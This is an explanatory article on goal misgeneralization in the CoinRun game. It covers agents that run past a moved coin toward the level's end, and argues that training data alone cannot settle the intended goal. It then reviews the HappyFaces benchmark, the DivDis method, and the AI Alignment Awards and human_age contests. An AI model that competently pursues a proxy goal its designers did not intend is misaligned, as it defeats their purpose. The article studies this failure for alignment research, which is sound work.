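# Public challenges to find the intended goal in CoinRun without goal labels

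## The CoinRun test and why its rewards do not settle the goal

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game that researchers use to study reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns its reward by touching a coin at the right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels until it played them well, then moved the coin. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

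Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. The intended goal in CoinRun is getting the coin. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, which earns the same reward in training but differs from the intended goal in new situations. Since 2022, several groups have publicly tried to recover the intended goal without goal labels. A goal label is any reward or answer that indicates whether a new situation satisfies the intended goal, such as a reward for touching a moved coin.

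Nobody seems to have run a contest that scored entries on this problem in CoinRun itself. In 2020 OpenAI, which created CoinRun, co-organized a competition on Procgen, a suite of 16 computer-generated games that includes CoinRun. AIcrowd, a platform for such contests, judged the warm-up round on CoinRun alone. But entrants were scored on how well their agents performed after a fixed amount of practice, not on which goal the agents had learned. The phrase "the CoinRun challenge" comes from *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company Aligned AI, and refers to the moved-coin test described above. The benchmarks and contests that people did organize on the problem used images or written proposals.

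### The game and the experiment

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* introduced CoinRun to measure whether an agent's skill carries over to levels it has never seen. A program generates the levels, so their number is practically unlimited. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the agent gets it, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps. OpenAI found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted badly, learning the particular levels more than the game, and saw some overfitting even with 16,000. Overfitting matters here because an agent that has only memorized its levels has no general skill to use in pursuing the wrong goal.

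Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent saw only the screen's pixels and learned through proximal policy optimization, a standard training algorithm. For the test, they put the coin at a random reachable place and let the agent play without further training. They got the same behaviour from ten training runs with different random seeds.

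An agent that runs rightwards through a level will hit some coins by accident, so it takes some care to show that it ignores them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect a coin that it could not see. Their trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm, averaging over ten runs. They found no such attraction, as the agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

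In a third comparison, Armstrong and colleagues set their conventionally trained agent against a crude program that only moves right, right and up, or right and down. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 moved-coin levels, and the program got it in 55.50%. They think it plausible that the 3.63-point difference comes from the agent avoiding monsters and lava, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Scores on this test, including the 71.70% that Aligned AI later reported for its own method, therefore have to be compared with a baseline of more than 50%.

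Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned instead. Its network has two outputs, an "actor" that picks the next move and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, still heading right, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The actor's goal is therefore best described as "move right" and the critic's as "be at the wall". Both can be called "reaching the right-hand end", but the training levels were evidently compatible with more than two goals.

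A simple fix is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. With a share of just 2% (about 2,000 levels, if the training set was the usual 100,000), the agents went past the coin far less often at test, and larger shares, up to 20%, helped more. Shah and colleagues instead trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and these agents went on to fetch coins placed anywhere in the level.

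It is a little surprising that 2% is enough. An agent that ignores the coin loses nothing in the other 98% of levels and still picks up around half the coins by accident in the 2%, so it misses the reward in only about one level in a hundred. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that so small a loss can leave the proxy goal in place. If the share of levels that tell the two goals apart is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best possible score, then some policy (a rule for choosing actions) within that margin still pursues the proxy goal perfectly. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find such a policy, and in CoinRun it mostly did not. But 2% may not be enough in other environments. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also tried, where a mouse trains to reach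 cheese in the upper right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

Moving the coin during training fixes the problem by rewarding the agent for reaching the coin in its new positions, and those rewards are goal labels. The public challenges involve the harder task of finding the intended goal without such labels.

### Two rewards that agree in training

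The cleanest statement of the failure is the one Armstrong and colleagues adapted from Langosco and colleagues. Let $E$ be the training levels and $E'$ the test levels. Let $R$ be the intended reward, which pays 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and $R'$ the proxy reward, which pays 1 when the agent first gets to the right-hand end. Write $\pi^R$ for a policy that collects as much $R$ as possible, and $\pi^{R'}$ likewise. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralization if some $R'$ exists for which

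$$\text{on } E:\quad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R}, \qquad\qquad \text{on } E':\quad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R}.$$

The agent behaves like a maximizer of $R'$ everywhere, and a maximizer of $R$ would behave the same way on the training levels.

The definition does not specify what "behaves like" means, and the other groups tighten it in different ways. Langosco and colleagues require low reward at test and behaviour that looks goal-directed, meaning that a mixture of goal-seekers explains the agent's path better than a mixture of arbitrary rule-followers. They checked this on paths they scripted in a small grid. A policy that kept going to the goal's old location was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and one that wandered at random once off its memorized route with probability 0.0674. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger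 environments, so in CoinRun, judging whether the agent is goal-directed depends on watching it and on probes like the permeable wall. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, which excludes failures due simply to lack of skill.

The designer wanted the agent to collect coins and rewarded the agent for collecting them. Shah and colleagues describe this feedback as correct but underspecified, meaning that several goals fit it. Rewording the reward would not change this if the levels stayed the same.

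A similar ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner watches someone act and tries to infer the reward behind the actions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why this inference can fail. The first, which Amin and Singh call representational and regard as superficial, is that some rewards differ on paper but recommend the same behaviour everywhere. For example, Langosco and colleagues set the reward for a CoinRun coin at 10 and Armstrong and colleagues set it at 1, but an ideal agent would act the same way under either. The second, which they call experimental, is that two rewards can recommend the same behaviour in every environment the learner has observed but different behaviour in some other environment. The ambiguity between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end is experimental.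 Amin and Singh show that a learner can remove experimental ambiguity by observing behaviour in further environments. If these are well chosen, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $d$, the number of states over which the reward is defined. This is consistent with the 2% result. It also implies that the learner needs evidence of what somebody wants in a level where the candidate goals call for different behaviour.

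### Two designers with the same data

Suppose two designers each train an agent. One wants it to collect coins, while the other wants it to reach the right-hand end of levels and has put a coin there as a marker. Each generates 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right and gives a reward of 10 when the agent gets there. The two data sets are identical, so any method that uses only those data must return the same answer to both designers, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

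A method that uses randomness fares no better. Let $p$ be the probability that it answers "coin", and let $q$ be the probability that the designer who walked in was the one who wanted coins. The chance of a correct answer is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

If each designer is equally likely, $q = \tfrac12$ and the whole expression equals $\tfrac12$, whatever $p$ is. Otherwise, the best policy is always to name the more likely goal, which succeeds with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. Any improvement over chance comes from $q$, which is a fact about designers that the levels do not contain. With $k$ equally likely goals, the probability of success falls to $1/k$.

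The same argument holds if the designers add unlabelled data, meaning images or game levels from the new situation without goal labels. Both designers can supply the same thousand screenshots of levels with the coin in odd places. The combined data sets are still identical, because the screenshots show that the coin isn't always at the right-hand end but not which of the two a designer wants the agent to reach. Perhaps only a designer who cares about coins would collect such screenshots, but a method that uses this fact relies on an assumption about how designers behave, that is, on $q$.

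An agent can also pursue both goals. If a level allows it to visit both the right-hand end and the coin, an agent that maximizes the average of the two rewards may satisfy either designer by taking a detour. This is a sensible way to handle the ambiguity when the goals are compatible, but it does not identify the intended goal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument a more general form. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but one lemma applies to every kind of goal. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution available for training. Suppose the environment is ambiguous in this way, the two objectives diverge badly somewhere else, and the training strategy might output any agent that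 performs optimally in training. Then the strategy may output an agent that pursues the wrong objective where the two diverge. The lemma doesn't say how likely this is, so its conclusion is weaker than the even odds above, but it needs no assumption about how common each kind of designer is.

Real training procedures are far from neutral, which is the most serious reply to the symmetry argument. Neural networks learn some features more readily than others, and this inductive bias acts as a prior. Brown and Young (2026) measured its strength in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them in combinations the agent had never seen. Training had not constrained which object the agent should prefer, but the preferences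 were orderly enough that a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did.

A learner does choose fairly consistently among goals that fit the rewards equally well, but its bias has no particular connection with what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape, the opposite of the tendency that Brown and Young report. The two experiments differ in their objects and in much else, which may well explain the difference. But a designer who assumed that the network's bias matched their own intention would have been right in one maze and wrong in the other. In CoinRun the bias leads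 away from the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that, when rewards are as underspecified as CoinRun's, misgeneralization is unavoidable unless the bias happens to match the intended behaviour.

A prior that favors simple explanations does not help in CoinRun, because "go right" is, if anything, simpler than the intended goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about the related problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do, without knowing how rational they are. It finds that even with a reasonable simplicity prior, observing behavior is not enough to distinguish the true account from others that would lead to very bad decisions, so some assumption about values has to come from outside the observations.

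A human who watches a few training levels will guess that the goal is to get the coin, because they have played other games where coins are things to collect and because this one is called CoinRun. For them, $q$ is far from one half. A machine could use the same knowledge without contradicting the symmetry argument, but somebody would have to supply it.

### Noticing, listing and choosing

"Recovering the intended goal" covers three separate tasks: noticing that the goal is ambiguous, listing the candidate goals, and choosing the intended one. The symmetry argument applies only to the third task.

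The ambiguity is hard to notice because the usual tests don't reveal it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes standard practice as training a model, testing it on held-out examples from the same source, and accepting it if it scores well. Many models can pass that test equally well and still behave differently on data from elsewhere. An agent that runs to the right would pass OpenAI's original test of generalization in CoinRun, since the unseen levels also have the coin at the end. To notice the ambiguity, someone has to think of it, or the learner has to encounter data that distinguishes the candidate goals.

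The best-known approach to listing possible goals is diversification, which trains several models to agree on the labelled data and disagree on the unlabelled data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this first, then chooses among the resulting models. The goals such a method can list depend on its unlabelled data. Levels with the coin in odd places separate "get the coin" from "go right", but it would take levels with a wall the agent can pass through to separate "go right" from "reach the wall". Without such levels, nothing in the data would lead the method to list "go right" and "reach the wall" as two goals.

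The help that a method might receive comes in four kinds, and they do very different amounts of work.

Rewards in the new levels settle the whole problem, including which goal to choose. The 2% mixture of levels with moved coins supplies such rewards. So does the method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which an adversary keeps proposing levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, until pursuing the proxy goal no longer earns a good score. They state that they assume a reliable reward for the true goal in the levels that distinguish the two goals.

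Unlabelled data can support noticing and listing, but they cannot support choosing by themselves. Lee, Yao and Finn also acknowledge this, and their procedure uses unlabelled data from the new situation and, in its second stage, a few labels for those data.

Hints about which features matter shift the prior. One example is a plain-language description of the task, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention as a line of earlier research. Hints can be hard to spot because they need not look like data. A researcher who tries several settings of a method and keeps the one that finds the coin has added information about the goal, even without supplying any rewards.

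Last, the system can ask a person. Shah and colleagues discuss keeping all the functions that fit the training data and deferring to a person wherever they disagree. They warn that a system that acts only when all the functions agree may be too cautious. Aligned AI's agent arrived at two candidate rewards, and the idea was to show a person one image typical of each and ask once which was right. The answer gives only one bit of information, but it is still a goal label. It also helps only if one of the two rewards matches the intended goal and the person can tell which image shows that goal.

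## HappyFaces in 2022: a benchmark that asks for both readings

In 2022, more than a year before its CoinRun result, Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a set of photographs for testing whether a program can list the goals that are consistent with its training. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry "HAPPY" and unsmiling ones always carry "SAD". A classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) can therefore get every label right by looking at the expression or by reading the word.

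The two rules give different answers for an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY". Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the forum post that introduced the images, warns that an ordinary neural network might call this face happy because the text is more prominent than the expression. That answer would be wrong if the designer wanted to recognize emotions, but correct if the designer wanted to extract text from images.

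HappyFaces is a much simpler version of the problem Aligned AI eventually wanted to solve. Aligned AI's goal was a system that could encounter something outside its training, such as a baby when it has only dealt with adults, notice that several goals fit what it has learned, and ask a person which is right. Stuart Armstrong, one of the benchmark's four authors, calls the skill this requires concept extrapolation, which means correctly extending a concept to situations where its old definition no longer works. HappyFaces uses an image classifier instead of an agent. The classifier retrains once on a whole batch of new images, and a person answers only one question at the end.

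Besides the labelled images, entrants get an unlabelled set containing all four combinations of face and word, and a validation set with equal numbers of each. Aligned AI withheld a similar test set. Entrants must produce two classifiers, one that sorts by expression and one that sorts by word. Neither counts as the intended one, so the symmetry argument is no obstacle. A person would choose between them by classifying one image in which face and word conflict. Aligned AI notes that this answer is more informative than an ordinary label because it also determines how to classify all the other conflicting images.

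### The two scores and the free 0.75

The task's difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict. At a mix rate of 10%, a method has to discover the second rule from one image in ten. Aligned AI considers a method more impressive if it needs fewer conflicting images, and hoped that a method would eventually work with a single one, or even with one the system had only imagined.

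Aligned AI set two scores. The first is the lowest mix rate at which performance exceeds 0.9, with both classifiers required to get more than 90% of the test images right. The second is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. If $P(r)$ is the performance of a method trained at mix rate $r$, this normalized area under the curve is

$$A = \frac{1}{0.3}\int_0^{0.3} P(r)\,dr,$$

and a method that was perfect throughout would score 1.

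Performance here is the average accuracy over the two classifiers and the four kinds of image, so a method can reach 0.75 without finding the second rule. For example, if someone submits two copies of a perfect text reader, the one entered as the text classifier is always right, while the one entered as the expression classifier is right only on the half of the images where face and word match. Averaging 100% and 50% gives 75%.

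The same figure comes out for any two identical classifiers that handle the matching images correctly. On a conflicting image, the right answer for one classifier is the wrong answer for the other. If both give the same answer, exactly one of them is right. If they give different answers, they are either both right or both wrong. Let $a$ be the share of conflicting images on which both are right, and $b$ the share on which both are wrong. Since half of the validation images match and half conflict, the score is

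$$\frac12 + \frac12\left(a + \frac{1-a-b}{2}\right) = \frac34 + \frac{a-b}{4}.$$

Two copies of one classifier never disagree, so $a$ and $b$ are both zero and the score is 0.75. Two classifiers that guess independently on the conflicting images have $a = b = \tfrac14$ and also score 0.75, which fits Aligned AI's remark that "mostly random behaviour" is enough to reach that score. A pair of classifiers can score higher only by disagreeing in the right direction on the conflicting images.

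This matters more for the area than for the 0.9 threshold. Two text readers fail the threshold at every mix rate because one of them scores only 50%, but they still get an area of 0.75. At a mix rate of zero, the unlabelled images contain no conflicts, so even a very good method's curve should start near 0.75 unless the method has another source of information.

### How DivDis finds a second rule

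Aligned AI chose DivDis, the diversification method from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, for comparison. DivDis uses one neural network in which a shared body turns each image into a list of features, and two or more "heads" (small final layers) each turn those features into an answer. Training one head per rule adds little compute because the heads share everything except the last layer.

Three things happen together during training. Each head learns to predict the labels on the labelled images, as any classifier would. On the unlabelled images, the heads pay a penalty for giving answers that carry information about each other. A further penalty, which Lee, Yao and Finn treat as optional, keeps each head's overall proportions of answers close to some expected proportions, usually those of the labelled set. Without it, a head could differ from its partner by calling every new image happy. Training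 minimizes the sum

$$\sum_i L_{\text{label}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{prop}}(f_i),$$

where $f_i$ is head $i$, the $\lambda$s are weights that the user sets, and the middle term is the mutual information between two heads' answers $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$:

$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j) = \sum_{u,v} p(\hat y_i=u,\hat y_j=v)\,\log\frac{p(\hat y_i=u,\hat y_j=v)}{p(\hat y_i=u)\,p(\hat y_j=v)}.$$

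Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other, and it is zero when the two are statistically independent. Lee, Yao and Finn point out that if the heads were instead rewarded for disagreeing as often as possible, one head could reverse the other's answer on every new image while relying on the same feature. Mutual information detects this, because an answer that is always the opposite of another can be predicted perfectly from it.

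In its final stage, DivDis chooses a head by ranking the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtaining true labels for the top few (16 by default), and keeping the head that gets most of them right. One label was enough in a test with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Lee, Yao and Finn also suggest showing a person heat maps of the regions each head relies on. This needs no labels for new images, but the person still has to know what the labels were supposed to capture. HappyFaces omits this stage because both heads count towards the score.

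DivDis works well under the right conditions. Lee, Yao and Finn tested it on Waterbirds, which contains pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They removed the training pictures in which bird and background didn't match, so either the bird or the background could predict the label perfectly. DivDis got 82.4% right on its worst of the four bird and background combinations, while an ordinary ensemble of two models got 34.8% on its worst. DivDis also did better with four labels from the new situation than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

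The right conditions include a mix rate near 50%, and the penalty explains why. Suppose that one head reads the words perfectly and the other reads the expressions perfectly, and that each answer is equally common. The heads then disagree on exactly the conflicting images, a share $r$ of the total, and their mutual information in bits is

$$I(r) = 1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

This is zero at $r = 0.5$, where the word gives no information about the face. It rises to 0.12 bits at a mix rate of 30%, 0.53 at 10%, and its maximum of 1 bit at 0%. So at a mix rate of 10%, DivDis penalizes the correct pair of heads quite heavily. A pair with balanced answers avoids the penalty only by disagreeing on half of all the unlabelled images. Since just 10% of those images conflict, the heads would have to disagree on at least another 40% in which face and word match and both readings give the same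 answer. The labels discourage this, because the matching images look like the ones on which both heads have learned the same answer. But the labels constrain the heads only on the labelled images, and a flexible enough network can fit those and still split similar images arbitrarily.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved a version of this for a toy problem. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The inputs are points in a square, the true rule separates left from right, and a false rule that fits the training data equally well separates top from bottom. They fixed one head on the false rule and trained a second with DivDis's penalty. The second head finds the true rule at a mix rate of 50%, but at 100% it learns a diagonal halfway between the two rules. The proof doesn't cover mix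 rates below 50%, which are the ones HappyFaces scores, but in experiments on joined digits and photographs, DivDis also did best at 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Changing the penalty's weight or adding heads did not make up for the loss. D-BAT, a rival method that trains its models to disagree on as many unlabelled images as they can, did best when the two features always conflicted. Using either penalty therefore implicitly assumes something about the mix rate.

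*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with HappyFaces, compared DivDis with ordinary training at five mix rates from 10% to 100%. Averaged over six image and text datasets, DivDis's advantage was again largest at 50% and shrank as the mix rate moved away from 50% in either direction.

The formula contains no term for faces, words, or any other feature a person would recognize. Benoit and colleagues proved that one can construct a large collection of classifiers in which no two agree on more than half of the new images and none does better than chance. When DivDis finds a sensible second rule, it does so partly because of the network's inductive bias. In tests by Benoit's team on Waterbirds and on pictures of household objects, replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy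 by 10 to 20 points. An entrant who picks a network because it is known to be good with faces has already supplied some information about the answer.

### Aligned AI's figures and later results

Aligned AI compared DivDis with "extrapolate" and "extrapolate low data", two versions of its own then-unpublished method. It had tuned the second for low mix rates. The best results were a performance of 0.925 at a 10% mix rate and an area of 0.903.

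The area is less impressive when measured from the 0.75 baseline. It covers about 61% of the distance from there to a perfect score, and the result at a 10% mix rate, 0.925, covers 70%. If 0.925 is the average of the two classifiers and both passed the 90% mark, as the rules require, then each was between 90% and 95%. That is still an achievement, because DivDis heavily penalizes the correct pair of heads at that mix rate, and Aligned AI's method evidently found something close to that pair anyway.

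Tuning needs some care, though, because a developer who adjusts a method for low mix rates has told it roughly how often to expect a conflict. Choosing settings by their score on the validation set, which contains all four combinations, would also bring in knowledge of both rules. The held-back test set would expose a method that had merely memorized the validation images, but not this kind of selection, because the test images conflict in the same two features. Lee, Yao and Finn found on Waterbirds that accuracy on ordinary held-out training data was a good guide to choosing DivDis's settings. But in the original Waterbirds, which they used, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures break the pattern, so the labels, unlike those in HappyFaces, still give some evidence about which feature matters.

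The post ended with an invitation to beat these figures, but nobody seems to have published an attempt. Even the later work by Aligned AI's own researchers, Daniels and colleagues, doesn't provide a figure to compare with 0.903, because HappyFaces is not among the six datasets in its main comparison.

In the comments on the post, someone planning a hackathon asked whether a single mix rate, perhaps 10%, would do instead of a range. The reply suggested two challenges, one at 50% and one at 10%. The closest thing to a set of later entries comes from a contest on a different dataset, which EffiSciences said was inspired by HappyFaces. *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (EffiSciences, 2023) describes the contest, which used old and young faces at a mix rate of 50% only. DivDis works best at that rate, so the results could not show whether anyone had improved on Aligned AI's figure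 at 10%.

### Clustering and cropping

One commenter on the post doubted that HappyFaces was about unfamiliar situations and thought it looked more like clustering, the standard problem of sorting unlabelled data into natural groups. The commenter suggested sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters. Two of them, A and B, will resemble the labelled images, with A's members mostly labelled happy and B's mostly labelled sad. The two classifiers that the benchmark requires both call A happy and B sad. For the remaining clusters, one calls C happy and D sad, and the other calls D happy and C sad.

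The commenter didn't expect this recipe to win, because its first step ignores the labels and might well group the faces by hair or lighting. Semi-supervised clustering, which uses labels for some groups to help find the others, would be a better fit. Low mix rates would presumably make even semi-supervised clustering hard, since at 10% the clusters C and D might each hold only one image in twenty.

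The objection seems to describe the task correctly, and no reply in the thread addresses it directly. A HappyFaces entrant sees a large sample of the new situation before having to answer, whereas a system that meets its first baby does not. Aligned AI effectively admits this gap when it says it hopes to work from a single image. The task still has value, though, because a method that could reliably separate the groups in a pile of unlabelled CoinRun screenshots would have found the two candidate goals, whatever the technique is called.

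The recipe also reveals an unstated assumption in the post, that the intended rule is one of the two the benchmark rewards. Once the four clusters are known, there are four ways to label C and D, and all of them fit the training labels. Besides the two that the benchmark rewards, a classifier could call both clusters happy, using the rule "smiling or marked HAPPY", or call both sad, using the rule "smiling and marked HAPPY". A designer might want either of these rules, but HappyFaces gives no credit for them, and DivDis tends to avoid them too. At a mix rate of 50%, all four combinations are equally common, so the "and" rule calls only a quarter of the images happy. The penalty on proportions discourages that if half of the labelled images are happy.

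The would-be hackathon organizer raised a more practical problem. The word sits in the lower part of each image and the face in the upper part, so an entrant could crop the images and train one classifier on the bottom halves and another on the top halves. This would require no unlabelled images, and both classifiers could score close to 1 even at a mix rate of zero. The reply was simply to ask people not to cheat this way, since they would be using "their own implicit knowledge of what the features are".

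In another comment, a writer whom Aligned AI addressed as Koen questioned whether this should count as cheating outside a contest. Koen agreed that implicit knowledge is bad form in a benchmark meant to test general abilities. But Koen argued that a customer buying a safety product would want it to contain as much knowledge of the problem as possible, and that including that knowledge would be ordinary safety engineering.

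Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know their product, and said it had meant HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool for monitoring systems already in use. The tool would detect and correct unexpected "model splintering", Armstrong's term for when the features a system relies on break down in new conditions. Engineers would add it to a system they had already trained using all their knowledge. Koen accepted this as a good way to frame it.

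The idea of a monitoring tool answers the cropping problem well. Engineers can crop an image only if they already know which two features might stop agreeing, and the tool is for the cases they did not foresee. This purpose also explains why the benchmark requires both rules and leaves the choice to someone else. But a monitoring tool would first have to discover that features had stopped agreeing and how many separate features were involved, whereas HappyFaces entrants know both facts from the start.

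The number of competing features matters. Lee, Yao and Finn also tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, any of which was enough to predict the training label. With two heads, its best accuracy was 98.1% for the handwritten digit, 66.5% for the house number, 62.5% for the item of clothing and 51.5% for the everyday photograph, where chance is 50%. Four heads raised the house number to 75.1% and the clothing to 66.1%, but the photograph only to 53.4%, against an estimated ceiling of 68.7%. Benoit and colleagues found no benefit from extra heads, but their digit-and-photograph and Waterbirds tests had only two competing features. The clustering commenter had also suspected that covering every possible split would take more than two classifiers, and on the collages even four heads, one for each feature, barely learned to use the photograph.

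## Two open contests in 2022 and 2023

Within a year of HappyFaces, two contests with prizes addressed the same problem. AI Alignment Awards opened in late 2022 and paid for written proposals. A French challenge opened in January 2023 and scored classifiers on human_age, a set of photographs.

### Prizes for written proposals

AI Alignment Awards ran two contests at the same time. One built on Langosco and colleagues' paper and was about how researchers could prevent or detect goal misgeneralization. Entrants could also suggest ways to tell when the failure was likely, or describe new examples of it. The organizers' example was an agent that was trained to care only about its next ten steps but learned to plan further ahead. The other contest was about the shutdown problem, which is how to build AI systems that will let people turn them off.

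Each entry was a 500-word essay. The organizers said they would often ask for a longer version of a promising idea, so that people could get feedback before spending time on formal work or experiments. They set the deadline at 1 March 2023 and later moved it to 1 May. They advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. The contest was mainly for people who had never done alignment research, and the organizers did not expect them to produce a full solution.

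The senior judges were Lauro Langosco, the first author of the CoinRun paper; Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI; Nate Soares, who ran a research organization and was the lead author of an early paper on the shutdown problem; and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. If many essays arrived, students and junior researchers would screen them first. A rules file on the contest's website allotted half the marks to explaining how a proposal addressed a core problem, and a quarter each to understanding the problem and explaining the proposal's limitations. When a reader pointed out that the file contradicted the website, the organizers said it was an old version and replaced it, so these weights may never have applied.

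Sam Bowman, who was helping to run another AI contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, worried that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would seem "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even if the judging was fair. He said his contest had reduced the problem somewhat by using more precise and partly quantifiable criteria. The organizers agreed that measurable criteria would be better, all else being equal, but replied that many core problems in alignment, including goal misgeneralization, were not yet defined well enough to have them.

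The reply is only partly convincing. The moved-coin test and HappyFaces both already produced numerical scores, but an entrant who knows the right answer can get a high score on the moved-coin test by rewarding the agent for fetching moved coins. A fair score would need rules about what outside help a method could use, and nobody had settled those.

### The three winning essays

AI Alignment Awards announced the results in July 2023. The two contests together drew 118 submissions, seven of which won final prizes totaling $61,000. The largest prize, $16,000, went to an entry on the shutdown problem. Three prizes, totaling $22,000, went to entries on goal misgeneralization. None of those three entries' abstracts reports an experiment, on CoinRun or anything else.

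Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for an essay on what a system learns in place of its intended goal. Ruthenis argues that training mostly instils an "upstream correlate" of the goal, as evolution gave humans a love of their children and not a desire to spread their genes. In CoinRun, moving right would be a natural candidate, because it leads to the coin in every training level. Ruthenis also suspects that what a system learns next depends on what it has already learned, so predicting the final result would require following training step by step. The essay gives a mathematical framework for the first idea and a rough sketch of one for the second. A better version might let designers who know what goal they want calculate how to set up training to produce it, using the network's inductive bias. Wentworth praised Ruthenis's "unusually strong grasp" of the upstream-correlates issue, but did not find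 the proposal particularly promising and noted that Ruthenis didn't either.

Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa won $6,000 for a plan to train an agent together with an explanation of why it does well. The explanation is a stack of circuits, each simpler than the one below and matched to it piece by piece, ending in one small enough to check exhaustively. If the pieces match, the explanation should hold in situations far more varied than the training data. In CoinRun, this might mean showing that the agent would do well wherever the coin was, without running it on every level.

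But the plan needs a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and Sousa lists this requirement among the plan's potential problems. If the function rewards coins, someone has already stated the intended goal. The ambiguity returns if the system learns the function from the training levels. Ngo called the entry rough but thought that some of its ideas, especially simplifying circuits in agents with several levels of control, could be promising with further work.

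The third winner, Paul de Font-Reaulx, who received $5,000, dealt most directly with choosing between goals. De Font-Reaulx argues that a sufficiently capable AI system could face unlimited possible situations, so people could never tell it all their preferences and it would have to predict many of them. Humans routinely predict each other's preferences, even about outcomes nobody has considered before. De Font-Reaulx explains this by proposing that human values form a hierarchy, in which people value one thing because they believe it leads to another. Someone who understood CoinRun this way would see that the designer values running right only because it leads to the coin, and would expect the agent to turn round when the coin was behind it.

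This describes the outside knowledge that the CoinRun agent lacks, but the essay does not provide a way to supply it. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that the ideas offer no practical solution yet and depend on empirical claims that could easily be false, such as claims about how well people predict each other's values. Wentworth found the idea of explicitly representing this hierarchy interesting and new to him, but said the paper did little to develop it technically.

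### The human_age challenge

EffiSciences, a French non-profit, instead ran a contest that scored entries with a single number. The contest opened on 6 January 2023 on Challenge Data, a machine-learning contest platform run partly by a team at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris.

EffiSciences introduced the problem with a medical example. Researchers trained a classifier to find collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it learned to find chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains are much easier to see than collapsed lungs, and the two appeared together in the training images. Such a classifier would tend to miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

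The human_age dataset reproduced this situation with photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. Each picture shows an old or young person with the word "old" or "young" printed over it. Entrants received 20,000 labelled images in which the word always matched the face, and about 70,000 unlabelled ones with equal numbers of all four combinations of face and word, a mix rate of 50%. The score was the share of unlabelled images that an entrant classified correctly by age. Entrants could also practise on human_hair, a smaller and easier set that used hair colour instead of age. EffiSciences published all the labels for that set.

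Entrants could not label images by hand or use other datasets. They could start from a pretrained network only if its training data was ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This presumably excluded networks built to estimate age. Teams had to submit their code to claim a prize.

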